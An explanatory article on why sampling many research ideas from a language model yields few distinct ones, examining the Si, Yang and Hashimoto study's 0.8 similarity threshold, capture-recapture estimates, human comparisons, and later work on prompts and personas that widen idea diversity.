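# The duplication plateau: why sampling more research ideas from a language model yields few new ones

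## How 4,000 generated ideas became about 200 distinct ones

When a large language model writes many research ideas on one topic, the number of distinct ideas climbs quickly at first and then levels off, because more and more of the new ideas repeat old ones. This is the duplication plateau. Stanford researchers Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) measured it in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* by having Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. Only about 200 per topic, or 5%, were distinct.

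The researchers' main experiment was a blind comparison between the model's ideas and those of human experts, in which reviewers found the model's ideas more novel. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* reports both this result and the duplication. It was published in 2025 by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the leading machine-learning conferences. The two results are compatible, though they appear to conflict, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how the researchers produced and counted the ideas.

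### Why generate thousands of ideas

A language model writes by sampling, a partly random process. Given a prompt (its input text), the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, and at 1, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At any temperature above 0, the same prompt can lead to a different answer each time.

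One can sample from a model many times and keep the best result. This works well on programming problems, because a model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on one of the next thousand, and running the programs shows which one works. Repeated sampling is a form of inference-time scaling, which means spending extra computation on running a model that is already trained.

Si and colleagues applied the approach to research ideas. They guessed that only a small fraction of the model's ideas would be good, so they wanted to generate a very large pool and rank it to find those few, a method they called over-generate and rank. The method depends on idea diversity, meaning how much the ideas in a set differ from one another, because duplicates give the ranking step nothing new to choose from.

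### From a topic to a pool of seed ideas

All seven topics concern prompting, which means changing a language model's input to get better results. The researchers took the topics from conference calls for papers: reducing social bias, improving code generation, safety and privacy, multilingual performance, factual accuracy, mathematical problem solving, and measuring a model's uncertainty. Prompting research needs little computing hardware, which mattered because the team planned to have people carry out some of the ideas later. Prompting is also a narrow field, and the count of about 200 distinct ideas applies to single topics within it.

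For each topic, the pipeline began with a literature search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the 20 June 2024 version) searched Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. It could search by keyword, look up a particular paper or fetch a paper's references, and it chose each query based on the results of earlier ones. The software kept the top 20 papers from each query and stopped at 120. The model then scored every paper from 1 to 10 based on whether it was relevant, reported experiments, and was interesting enough to inspire new projects.

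The model next generated seed ideas, which are short research ideas written before any full proposal. Each has a title, a problem, existing methods, a motivation, a proposed method and an experiment plan. One seed idea on uncertainty, "Adaptive Precision Boundary Probing", proposes that a model answer a question with a wide confidence interval and then narrow the interval step by step, justifying the added precision each time. The team kept seed ideas short because the model's interface capped the length of each output, and because they could explore more ideas with the same number of tokens.

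Si described part of the process in an October 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Can AIs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* The model wrote five ideas at a time, so 4,000 ideas required about 800 requests. Every prompt included six examples, which the researchers wrote by summarising published prompting papers in the seed-idea format. One example was Chain-of-Verification, in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and then revises the draft.

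The researchers expected repetition and took three measures against it. They included published papers in only half of the prompts, a detail they mention only in an appendix. When they did include papers, they inserted the titles and abstracts of ten chosen at random from the 20 highest-ranked, so that the selection varied between requests. They also listed the titles of all the ideas generated so far and told the model not to repeat them. Even with these measures, only about 5% of the ideas were distinct, and a model given only the topic 4,000 times might have done worse.

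None of these measures was elaborate, and Si called the title list a "simple attempt". A title gives little detail about the method, so a model can avoid every title on the list and still repeat an earlier idea. Because the list made each prompt depend on earlier output, the 4,000 ideas were also not independent draws from one fixed distribution, which matters for any statistical estimate of how many ideas the model could have produced in all.

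Si and colleagues do not state their sampling temperature, though a low one would by itself make repetition more likely. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares several idea-generating systems, including one labeled RIA, which has the same two stages as the Stanford agent, seed generation and proposal expansion. It lists a temperature of 1.0 for RIA's seeds and 0 for its proposals. Even if RIA is the Stanford agent, these are the later experiment's settings, and the 2024 runs may have used others.

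### Counting the distinct ideas

Each topic's 4,000 ideas form about eight million pairs, too many to compare by hand, so the researchers used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The researchers used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, freely available model from the Sentence-Transformers software library.

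Two embeddings $u$ and $v$ can be pictured as arrows from a common origin. Their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Si and colleagues went through the ideas in the order in which the model had written them, and compared each with every earlier idea on the same topic. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th idea, that idea was a near-duplicate when

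$$\max_{j<i}\ \cos(e_i, e_j) > 0.8$$

and otherwise it counted as distinct. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The researchers settled on this threshold after looking at pairs of ideas themselves, and how much the count of 200 owes to that choice is a question of its own. Under this rule the first idea in a family of look-alikes enters the count, and the later ones drop out.

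For example, the nearest neighbour in the pool to the interval-narrowing idea described above was "Contextual Confidence Oscillation", in which a model pauses at checkpoints while working through a query and restates how confident it is. Their similarity was 0.70, so they counted as two ideas under the rule.

Si and colleagues plotted the results in two panels, both averaged over the seven topics. The left panel shows the share of distinct ideas in each successive bucket of generated ideas, which is in effect the slope of the running total in the right panel. That share keeps falling, so the total levels off at around 200.

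Si told The Cognitive Revolution that most ideas in the early batches were new and most in the later ones were repeats. The 5% figure is an average over the whole run, so it overstates the share of new ideas near the end. As a hypothetical example, if the first 200 ideas had included 100 distinct ones, the other 3,800 would have supplied only 100 more, fewer than 3 in every 100. That later rate matters much more than the average when deciding whether to keep sampling.

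It is harder to tell whether the curve ever becomes completely flat. If the total grew logarithmically, each doubling of the sample would add about the same number of new ideas, so enough sampling would still produce more. At a true ceiling, more sampling would add none. Si mentioned runs of 8,000 and even 10,000 ideas per topic to test the limit, but the published analysis covers 4,000. When the interviewer asked about this, Si left the question open. A narrow topic may hold only a finite number of ideas, or it may hold many more than the model can generate. Si thought one could blame the model itself only after better decoding methods, or further training for diversity, had failed.

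The 95% repetition rate may not apply to language models in general. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), an earlier study of product ideas, estimated that its basic prompt could produce about 3,700 distinct ideas and found 13.8% of the output repetitive.

### From 200 seeds to a ranked list

The model expanded the surviving seed ideas into full proposals, each with a step-by-step experiment plan, worked test cases and a fallback plan. The proposals that went to human reviewers averaged almost 1,200 words.

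A filter then removed proposals that were unoriginal or impractical. To check originality, the software retrieved the ten published papers most relevant to each proposal, and the model compared the proposal with each paper. A proposal was rejected if any of the papers was equivalent to it. The feasibility check removed proposals that needed extensive manual labour or more hardware than an academic lab would have. It also removed proposals that contradicted themselves, such as one that assumed access to a model only through its public interface but required its internal weights. Together, the two checks removed about 1% of the remaining proposals, or roughly two per topic, compared with the 95% removed earlier as near-duplicates.

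The team ranked the remaining proposals with a Swiss-system tournament. In each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared pairs of proposals with similar scores so far, and the one it judged better gained a point. After five rounds, each proposal had a score between 0 and 5. The team used pairwise comparisons because language models did poorly when asked to predict a paper's score directly. Given one accepted and one rejected submission to ICLR 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The team chose five rounds after a trial on 1,200 ICLR 2024 submissions, where that setting gave the widest gap in average review score between the top ten papers (6.42) and the bottom ten (4.69). The ranker's choices matched human experts' judgments far less well on the study's own ideas.

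### How novel ideas can come from a repetitive pool

For the human study, 49 researchers in natural language processing wrote one idea each, for $300 apiece and the chance of a $1,000 bonus. The team matched these by topic with 49 of the agent's top-ranked ideas. As a third condition, Si picked 49 ideas by hand from the agent's output, to see how good the agent's best ideas might be. The ranker had also chosen 17 of these. A language model rewrote every proposal in a uniform style so that the writing would not reveal its origin. Then 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each idea came from.

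On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas that Si picked by hand averaged 5.81. The gap between AI and human ideas remained statistically significant when the researchers averaged the scores for each idea, and when they compared the scores that a single reviewer had given to both kinds. On the review form, a 5 meant that an idea differed from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably differed enough. The average score for the AI ideas was slightly closer to 6 than to 5.

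The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average the writers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of their past ideas. AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but the difference was not significant. The reviewers judged only proposals, so their scores don't show whether the ideas would work.

This is consistent with a pool in which 95% of the ideas were repeats, because novelty and diversity involve different comparisons. Reviewers judged whether an idea differed from work that had appeared online before July 2024, while the duplicate count compared it with the model's other ideas. A system that returned the same new idea 4,000 times would score very well on novelty but have no diversity.

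The originality filter's results support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an equivalent published paper for at most about 1% of the proposals, while the great majority of seed ideas closely matched ideas the model had already generated. The filter relied on the model's judgement and a search for ten papers, so the 1% is weak evidence that the ideas were original. Still, it fits Si's impression, after reading them all, that the AI ideas were "almost weird", further from the papers people were publishing and less grounded in existing work. Reviewers remarked that human ideas tended to apply or combine known techniques. If a model reuses a few approaches that differ from researchers' own, a researcher will find one of its ideas inventive but hundreds of them repetitive.

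The reviewers saw very few duplicates. The pipeline had removed near-duplicates before ranking the ideas, and the AI condition used only 4 to 11 of the roughly 200 distinct ideas on each topic. Each reviewer scored an average of 3.8 ideas, a mix of AI and human ones from one to three topics, so repetition across the pool could hardly have affected their scores.

The study also has no human curve to compare with the model's, because each expert contributed only one idea. It doesn't show how soon 49 researchers, asked for 80 ideas each on the same topic, would have begun to repeat themselves and one another.

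## What the duplicate count measures

Si and colleagues counted an idea as new only if its similarity to every earlier idea on the topic was 0.8 or less. This rule gave 200 distinct ideas out of 4,000, and another rule could have given a very different number. Part of the plateau comes from the rule and would appear with any source of ideas.

### Why the count must flatten

Any two ideas that both counted as new have a similarity of 0.8 or less, so their embeddings point at least about 37 degrees apart. Only a finite number of embeddings can all be that far apart, just as only so many coins fit on a table without overlapping. Once there is no room for another, the rule counts every further idea as a duplicate, however good it is.

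The number of distinct ideas that can be counted depends on the topic. The embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, represents each text with 384 numbers. A space with that many dimensions has room for more than $10^{80}$ embeddings far enough apart to count as distinct, so its geometry alone would never stop the count at 200. But ideas on one topic, written in one format, occupy a small part of that space. In the extreme case where every embedding lay within 18 degrees of some central direction, any two would be within 36 degrees of each other, close enough to count as duplicates, and the count would stop at 1.

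A group of experts would also reach a plateau under this rule if they kept proposing ideas on one topic for long enough. Sources of ideas differ in the level of the plateau and how quickly the count reaches it, and both depend on how finely the rule separates ideas.

In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2011) faced the same problem with ideas from people. Anyone can change a detail and call the result a new idea, so the number of possible ideas is finite only after one decides which differences are too small to count. Among 290 student proposals for new products, they found 271 distinct ideas when they counted only near-identical proposals as repeats, 147 when they grouped proposals by specific shared need, and 88 when they grouped them by general category.

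The 2024 rule could make the count too low because the researchers compared each idea with all earlier ideas, including those they had already marked as duplicates. Suppose idea B is close to idea A, and idea C is close to B but not to A. B and C are both marked as duplicates, although C is far enough from A to count. In a pool with thousands of variations, chains like this could link quite different ideas. When Kornish and Ulrich linked proposals that raters had called identical, such chains put a combined backpack and umbrella in the same cluster as a hands-free coffee sleeve. They solved the problem by treating a group as one idea only if every member matched every other member.

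### What falls on either side of 0.8

Si and colleagues print three seed ideas about measuring a model's uncertainty, each with its nearest neighbour. The pair with a similarity of 0.70 is the interval-narrowing idea and its checkpoint neighbour, described earlier. Both start from the complaint that existing confidence scores are static, but they call for different experiments, so counting them as two ideas seems right.

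The pair at 0.77 is harder to judge. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" has the model answer as several imagined experts with contradictory views, each giving a confidence score, and uses the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty. "Quantum Superposition Prompting" has the model list several interpretations of a query, give each a weight, and then work through a series of "measurement" prompts that turn the weights into probabilities. They count as two ideas, although both use the same metaphor and have the model consider several weighted possibilities at once.

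At a similarity of 0.81, "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" count as one idea. Both repeatedly break a query into smaller parts, get a confidence estimate at each level and combine the estimates. They differ mainly in when they stop splitting the query and in the formula for combining the estimates.

The two quantum embeddings are about 40 degrees apart and count as two ideas, while the two fractal embeddings are about 36 degrees apart and count as one. The difference between those angles is less than four degrees, and a supervisor might well treat either pair as a single project. *StructSim* (2026), a study of how to measure the similarity of ideas, separates an idea's core mechanism from its supporting modules. It tests whether a similarity measure can distinguish a variant that keeps the mechanism from one that keeps only the modules. By that standard,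 the fractal ideas share a mechanism, and the quantum ideas arguably do too.

*Prompting Diverse Ideas*, by Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, also used a threshold of 0.8, on ideas for products that college students might buy, and its examples show the same leniency. Two clothing repair kits scored 0.82 and counted as one idea. Two portable seat cushions, one filled with gel and the other with memory foam, scored 0.74 and counted as two, although the researchers labelled them "almost identical". Counting reworded copies as separate ideas makes the number of distinct ideas too high.

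Other errors make the number too low, because texts can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their ideas. Meincke and his co-authors give the example of a heated coffee mug and a desk lamp, whose descriptions scored 0.36 partly because they have a similar structure. Seed ideas share much more, since all of them follow the same template and those on one topic open with much the same complaint about existing methods.

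The embedding model may also have cut off the ends of the ideas. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, luciancap001 asked why the tokenizer for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the software that splits text into tokens, allowed up to 512 tokens when the model seemed to be designed for 256. Tom Aarsen of the Sentence Transformers organisation replied that the model's developers had set the limit at 256 because the training texts were shorter than that and the model did worse on longer inputs than on the same inputs cut to 256. The interval-narrowing idea runs to almost 280 words, or perhaps 350 tokens. If Si and colleagues kept the default setting, the comparison left out the idea's experiment plan and the last part of its method, but kept the problem, existing methods and motivation, where ideas on one topic are most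 alike.

It is unclear which kind of error is larger. Si and colleagues give no error rate for the threshold they chose by eye. *Facilitating Asynchronous Idea Generation and Selection with Chatbots* (2025) instead compared its similarity scores with human labels on 84 pairs of ideas and chose the cut-off that agreed best, which still matched only 83% of the human judgments.

A similarity score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning across studies either. *NovAScore* (2024), a method for scoring how much new information a document contains, treats two pieces of information as almost identical above 0.85 and as similar above 0.6. *New Exam Security Questions in the AI Era* (2025) calls test questions "near-duplicates" only at 0.90 or higher. These studies compare different kinds of text, so their cut-offs can't be used to correct the 0.8 cut-off, but they show how much the choice depends on convention.

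Recounting the non-duplicate ideas at other thresholds would be easy. Each idea has one highest similarity to the ideas before it, and the count at any threshold is the number of ideas for which that similarity does not exceed the threshold. The change in the count between 0.80 and 0.85 would show how much the figure of 200 depends on the exact threshold.

The three printed ideas also seem inconsistent with the 95% duplication rate. Si and colleagues describe them as randomly sampled, but two of the three have no neighbour above 0.8. Every duplicate has such a neighbour by definition, so at a 95% rate at most 5% of ideas could lack one. The chance that a random sample of three would include two or more ideas without such a neighbour is below 1%.

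This may have an innocent explanation. The uncertainty topic may have had fewer duplicates than average, or the researchers may have taken the three ideas from an early batch. They may also have drawn them from the 200 or so survivors and searched the whole pool for neighbours. In that case, the model might have generated many of the survivors only once, with a few large groups of similar ideas making up most of the 3,800 repeats. Three ideas are far too few to overturn a count of 4,000, but the last possibility matters for estimating how many new ideas the model could still produce.

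### Estimating how many ideas remain

Repeated ideas help estimate how many ideas have yet to appear. Kornish and Ulrich borrowed capture-recapture estimation, a technique from wildlife ecology. Someone who catches and releases fish and keeps catching the same ones can infer that the lake holds few fish. Frequent repeats likewise suggest a small supply of ideas.

Suppose a method can produce $T$ distinct ideas, each equally likely on every draw, and that no draw affects another. One draw misses a given idea with probability $1 - 1/T$, so $N$ draws all miss it with probability $(1 - 1/T)^N$, which is close to $e^{-N/T}$ when $T$ is large. The expected number of distinct ideas after $N$ draws is therefore

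$$U = T\left(1 - e^{-N/T}\right)$$

and the chance that the next idea is new is $e^{-N/T}$. A researcher who knows $N$ and $U$ can solve for $T$ numerically. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* gives the same equation in an appendix, with $a$ in place of $1/T$. Its main text describes $U$ as the number of repeats, which would give the wrong answer, but the published code subtracts the repeats from $N$ before solving.

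For 4,000 draws and 200 distinct ideas, the solution is $T \approx 200$. The model predicts about 79 distinct ideas after 100 draws, 126 after 200 and 199 after 1,000. The remaining 3,000 draws would add about one idea.

This estimate is weak because when draws outnumber distinct ideas twenty to one, the equation returns the number already observed. The predicted curve may also level off too abruptly. It is essentially flat a quarter of the way through, while the batch-by-batch fall in new ideas that Si and colleagues report sounds more gradual.

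We would expect a slower decline if some ideas are much more likely than others. Suppose that 160 common ideas account for 99% of a model's output and 5,000 rare ones share the remaining 1%. In 4,000 draws, all the common ideas would appear, along with about 40 of the rare ones. The observed total would be about 200, and the equation would again give $T \approx 200$, although the model could produce 5,160 ideas. Another 4,000 draws would add roughly 40 more. A curve can therefore look flat on a chart even when the model could still produce many new ideas, though reaching them would take a very large number of samples.

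Kornish and Ulrich used the observed frequencies of repeated ideas to check how much unequal probabilities affected their estimates. Accounting for them raised the estimates in all five data sets, by 4% to 10%. Their ideas came from many people and repeated rarely, so the error could be much larger for a model that produces some ideas far more often than others.

The estimate also requires each idea to be generated without access to the earlier ones. Si and colleagues broke this condition by listing earlier titles in the prompt. If the list reduced repetition as intended, independent sampling would have produced fewer distinct ideas. If the hundreds of similar titles instead made the model repeat itself more, independent sampling might have produced more. The published count can't separate these effects.

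Generating five ideas per request is probably a smaller problem. Kornish and Ulrich's students also contributed about five ideas each and presumably avoided repeating themselves. Simulating this behaviour barely changed the estimates, because a repeat within five ideas is unlikely anyway.

### Product ideas from GPT-4 and from students

Meincke and his co-authors applied the same equation to OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked it for ideas for physical products for American college students, priced below about 50 dollars, and generated roughly 1,200 ideas per run, with five runs for each of two prompts. The basic prompt just asked for ideas. The chain-of-thought prompt had the model work in steps, first listing short titles, then revising them to be bolder and more different, and then writing the descriptions. The basic prompt had 13.8% repeats and an estimated $T$ of around 3,700, the figure mentioned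 earlier. The chain-of-thought prompt had 11.7% repeats and an estimated $T$ of around 4,700.

The two estimates describe the same model and the same brief, yet $T$ rose by 1,000 when the prompt changed. The number of possible student products doesn't depend on the prompt, so $T$ must describe what a particular method can reach, as Meincke and his co-authors also say. The gap between the prompts is also less certain than it looks. It rests on a difference of 2.1 percentage points, or about 25 ideas in a run of 1,200, and the equation gets from 25 to 1,000 by extrapolating well beyond the data. GPT-4's context also included all its previous ideas, so these draws were not independent either.

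Even so, sample size can't explain the gap between GPT-4's product ideas and Claude's research ideas. With $T$ at 3,700, a run of 4,000 product ideas would contain about 2,445 distinct ones, or 61%, compared with the 5% that Si and colleagues found for research ideas. The product brief was broader, and each idea was a paragraph of 40 to 80 words with no research template. The product study also used a different embedding model, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. Any of these differences, or the difference between the language models, could have lowered the measured repetition.

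The 2024 study has no human curve. The nearest substitute is Kornish and Ulrich's collection of 1,368 ideas from business and engineering students, in five sets of 232 to 311. Human raters read lists of about 80 ideas and marked those that were identical or essentially identical. The share of distinct ideas in each set was 87% to 96% when the researchers required 70% of the raters who saw a pair to agree that it was a duplicate, and 69% to 87% when they required only half.

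Under the stricter standard, Kornish and Ulrich's estimates of $T$ ranged from 1,103 to 2,735. The lowest was for classroom technologies, the narrowest brief. The margins of error are wide; for one set of student products, the estimate was 2,115, with a 95% interval from 1,333 to 3,333. The table below uses the equal-probability equation to put the estimates on a common scale.

| Source of the ideas | Estimated $T$ | Distinct after 100 | Distinct after 1,000 | Distinct after 4,000 |
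|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, research ideas on one topic | 200 | 79 | 199 | 200 |
| Students, classroom technologies | 1,103 | 96 | 658 | 1,074 |
| Students, products for college students | 2,115 | 98 | 797 | 1,796 |
| GPT-4 with the basic prompt, products for college students | 3,700 | 99 | 876 | 2,445 |

On these figures, a large enough collection of people's ideas would also contain many repeats. Of 4,000 student ideas about classroom technology, 73% would be repeats, still well below the model's 95%. The gap appears early, with 96 distinct ideas in the students' first 100 and 79 in the model's.

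The last two rows, which share a brief, show why such comparisons need care. When Meincke and his co-authors measured both sources with the same embedding model, the student ideas were more varied. The average similarity between two ideas was 0.243 for students and 0.377 for GPT-4 with the basic prompt. GPT-4 still appears to have the larger supply of ideas in the table, probably because human raters identified repeats in one case and a lenient similarity threshold was used in the other.

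The standard for a duplicate matters just as much within the student data. Allowing for unequal probabilities raised the estimate of 2,115 to 2,334. When Kornish and Ulrich counted specific shared needs instead of individual ideas, the estimate fell to 225, close to the 200 for Claude's research ideas. If a similarity of 0.8 between two seed ideas is closer to a shared need than to a strict repeat, the model's plateau looks much less unusual.

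The student sets also combine ideas from 47 to 63 people, about five from each. Meincke and his co-authors point out that pooling independent contributions probably gives more variety than any one person or brainstorming team could. If one student had been asked for all 290 product ideas, they might have started repeating themselves much sooner.

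## Why models repeat ideas and what widens the range

The 2024 count comes from one model and one pipeline. Studies published in 2026, with newer models and far more ideas, still find that models' ideas are more similar to each other than people's are. They also show that the gap depends heavily on the prompt, since some prompts make a model's ideas as varied as people's and others make them more repetitive.

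### Newer models and research agents

The largest comparison is *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026), which analysed 219,655 ideas from 155 research areas in 12 scientific fields. Each run started from the titles and abstracts of five related papers and produced one idea. Tang and Yang combined five language models with five agent frameworks, programs that lead a model through steps such as searching the literature, criticising its own drafts or ranking rival hypotheses. The simplest framework only prompted the model once for an idea. All five frameworks included an instruction to be novel, and one required something "unlike anything seen before".

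A language model then reduced every idea and every human paper to its research question and method, which removes some differences of style. Tang and Yang embedded the results and averaged the distance between all pairs in an area:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

The models' ideas had an average breadth of 0.554, compared with 0.599 for the human papers, a gap of 7.5%. Mathematics was the only field where the models' ideas were more spread out than the human papers, and the difference of 0.008 was insignificant. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the lowest breadth of the five models, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. However, the budget limited it to 2,400 runs, all based on papers from 2022.

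Breadth measures the average distance between ideas, so duplicates barely lower it. Suppose a pool of 4,000 ideas contains 200 different ones, each appearing 20 times. Only about one pair in 210 would be two copies of the same idea, so the average distance would drop by about half a percent. A pool as repetitive as the one from 2024 could therefore score almost as well as a pool with no repeats. The 7.5% gap means that the models' ideas are modestly closer together on average, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2024 duplication rate.

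The task itself may explain some of this. An idea that combines five papers will tend to lie between them, so a collection of such ideas is less spread out than the original papers, which were the human baseline here. The models' ideas stayed close to their starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322 from the centre of the five, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of them. However, a paper that cites only one of the five has less reason to stay near the other four.

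### The kinds of idea that models favour

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared human and model ideas by type rather than by distance. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. A language model extracted each paper's core idea and picked out a handful of earlier works that had probably inspired it. Each of nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed an idea, so each human idea has nine counterparts based on the same works.

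An automatic annotator sorted the ideas into seven categories by the gap they addressed and seven by their method. The gap was a need to connect separate lines of work in 12.1% of human ideas and, depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of model ideas. The main method was merging or reconciling existing approaches in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas. Chen and colleagues also had ideas from two of the models summarised in one sentence each. "Integrate" was the main verb in 34.2% of those summaries, compared with 2.35% for the human ideas. People were much more likely than the models to replace one component of an existing method with another.

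The prompt may have encouraged this, since it described the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas from existing literature". But Chen and colleagues report that other wordings produced the same preference. The human ideas also come from published papers, and peer review may have filtered out some plainer combinations.

A model that often proposes combining things isn't necessarily repeating ideas, because two such proposals may otherwise have nothing in common. But when the topic and the starting papers are fixed, the type of idea is much of what can still vary. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which come from different companies, produced ideas with an average similarity of 0.83 when they started from the same papers. Their ideas were less similar to the human idea, at 0.72 and 0.78.

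Letting these two models reason at length before answering narrowed their range of ideas further. The share of ideas that were about connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Tang and Yang also found that only 10.5% of the models' ideas raised a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. The 2024 idea about narrowing confidence intervals and its nearest neighbour fit this pattern, since they address the same complaint with different methods.

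### Why separate sessions converge

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) explains the repetition with two concepts from research on human creativity. The first is knowledge partitioning, which means that each person knows a different small part of what humanity knows, so different people start with different ideas. A language model learns a single distribution from everybody's text, and each new session draws its first idea from that distribution. The second is fixation, the tendency of early ideas to shape later ones. Models are prone to it because they compute every token from the preceding text, including their own earlier ideas.

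To test this, the researchers asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of OpenAI's GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time. They worried that embeddings would reflect wording as well as meaning, so they had a model sort each idea by health goal, psychological need and product form. These three attributes have 28 categories in total, which allow 810 combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 of the combinations and GPT-4o's covered 89.

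Almost all of the difference arose between sessions. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions. Within a session, people and GPT-4o added new categories at the same rate, about 1.02 per idea. So a GPT-4o session loses variety no faster than a person does, and the human pool is more varied because it draws on 99 people. Kornish and Ulrich's student collections also benefit from drawing on many people.

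In at least one newer model, separate sessions start with even more similar ideas. The first ideas from ten sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers accessed in August 2026, covered 4.2 categories, compared with the three that ten identical ideas would have covered.

Deng and colleagues also counted unique ideas in a way similar to the 2024 study. They linked any two ideas with a similarity above 0.8 and treated each linked group as a single concept. By this measure, 47.8% of GPT-4o's 990 ideas were unique, compared with 36.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.8% for people. This is close to the human comparison that the 2024 study lacked, except that the ideas were for products. The human figure is probably too high, because people word the same thought in different ways. For example, two suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37.

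Part of the convergence may come from preference training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Deng and colleagues, citing Zhang and colleagues' *Verbalized Sampling* (2026), argue that merging many raters' judgements into one signal pulls the model towards typical answers. The result is mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on a few favoured answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also examines mode collapse. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) reports that base models, which have not had preference training, do better on both. The fitness experiments can't isolate this cause because they never compare the same model before and after preference training. GPT-5.6 Sol's narrower start is consistent with this explanation, but that model differs from GPT-4o in many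 other ways.

In the 2024 pipeline, the prompts for a topic differed in little more than the list of earlier titles and the choice of papers, so they did little to vary Claude 3.5 Sonnet's starting point.

### Models, personas and other prompts

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, tested many possible remedies on the familiar brief of products under $50 for college students. Their diversity score is one minus the average similarity among 100 ideas, so a higher score means more varied ideas.

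| Source of the 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---:|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Pool of four vendors' models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o with problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting | 0.698 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o with the plain prompt | 0.679 |
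| GPT-4o at temperature 0 | 0.618 |
| GPT-4o after making each idea bolder twice | 0.575 |
| o3-mini | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o with one idea per session | 0.452 |

The Claude model, the same June 2024 version that Si and colleagues used, ranked in the middle. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, came much closer to the students. If research ideas behave like product ideas, a different model from the same period might have repeated itself less in the 2024 study. Newer models did not always score higher. With the plain prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, had the lowest score of any model because it kept proposing desk organisers.

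Pooling 25 ideas from each of four vendors' models gave a score that was statistically indistinguishable from the students'. But three of the four models already scored above 0.75, and the pool beat the best of them by only 0.007. The main benefit of pooling is that the user doesn't have to find out which model gives the most varied ideas. Pooling looks even weaker for research ideas. Tang and Yang measured an average distance of 0.570 between ideas from different models, above the models' overall average of 0.554 but below the human figure of 0.599.

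Temperature had a smaller effect than the choice of model. Raising it from 0 to 1 took GPT-4o from 0.618 to 0.679. Deng and colleagues tried higher temperatures. At 1.5, GPT-4o's category combinations increased only from 89 to 97, and at 2.0 the text was often garbled.

Personas worked much better. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o write from the viewpoint of 20 random characters, such as a nursing student on night shifts, or meet a random constraint, such as a product that folds flat into an envelope. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt raised the score only to 0.686, so the added material probably has to be relevant to the task.

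The choice of persona also affects the range of ideas. With GPT-4o, Deng and colleagues got 208 category combinations using personas of randomly chosen ordinary people, as many as from the human participants, and 164 using personas of well-known figures in the fitness business. They suggest that the famous names are close together in what the model has learned, so they lead to similar ideas. The difference was smaller with GPT-5.6 Sol.

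Ordinary personas made GPT-4o stick more closely to its early ideas, and new categories per idea fell from 1.02 to 0.88. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model drafted and revised titles, brought the rate back up to 1.07. Together, the two techniques produced 264 combinations, well above the people's 208, and left no pairs above the 0.8 similarity threshold among 990 ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well using both techniques, with 263 combinations. The same draft-and-revise procedure did not help human participants.

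These results are strong evidence that models can produce more varied ideas than they do under a plain prompt. It is less clear whether personas would help as much with a narrow technical topic, because a night-shift nurse's experience is clearly relevant to fitness products but much less so to measuring a language model's uncertainty. Giving the model a problem to solve may work better for such topics. GPT-4o scored 0.739 when it had to find new solutions to problems that students had identified, which fits Tang and Yang's finding that models rarely change the question on their own.

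Two of the interventions backfired. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o make each idea bolder, and then bolder again, many of the products gained scents. In their chain-of-thought prompt, they also asked for bold ideas but had the model make them different from one another, which may be why it helped.

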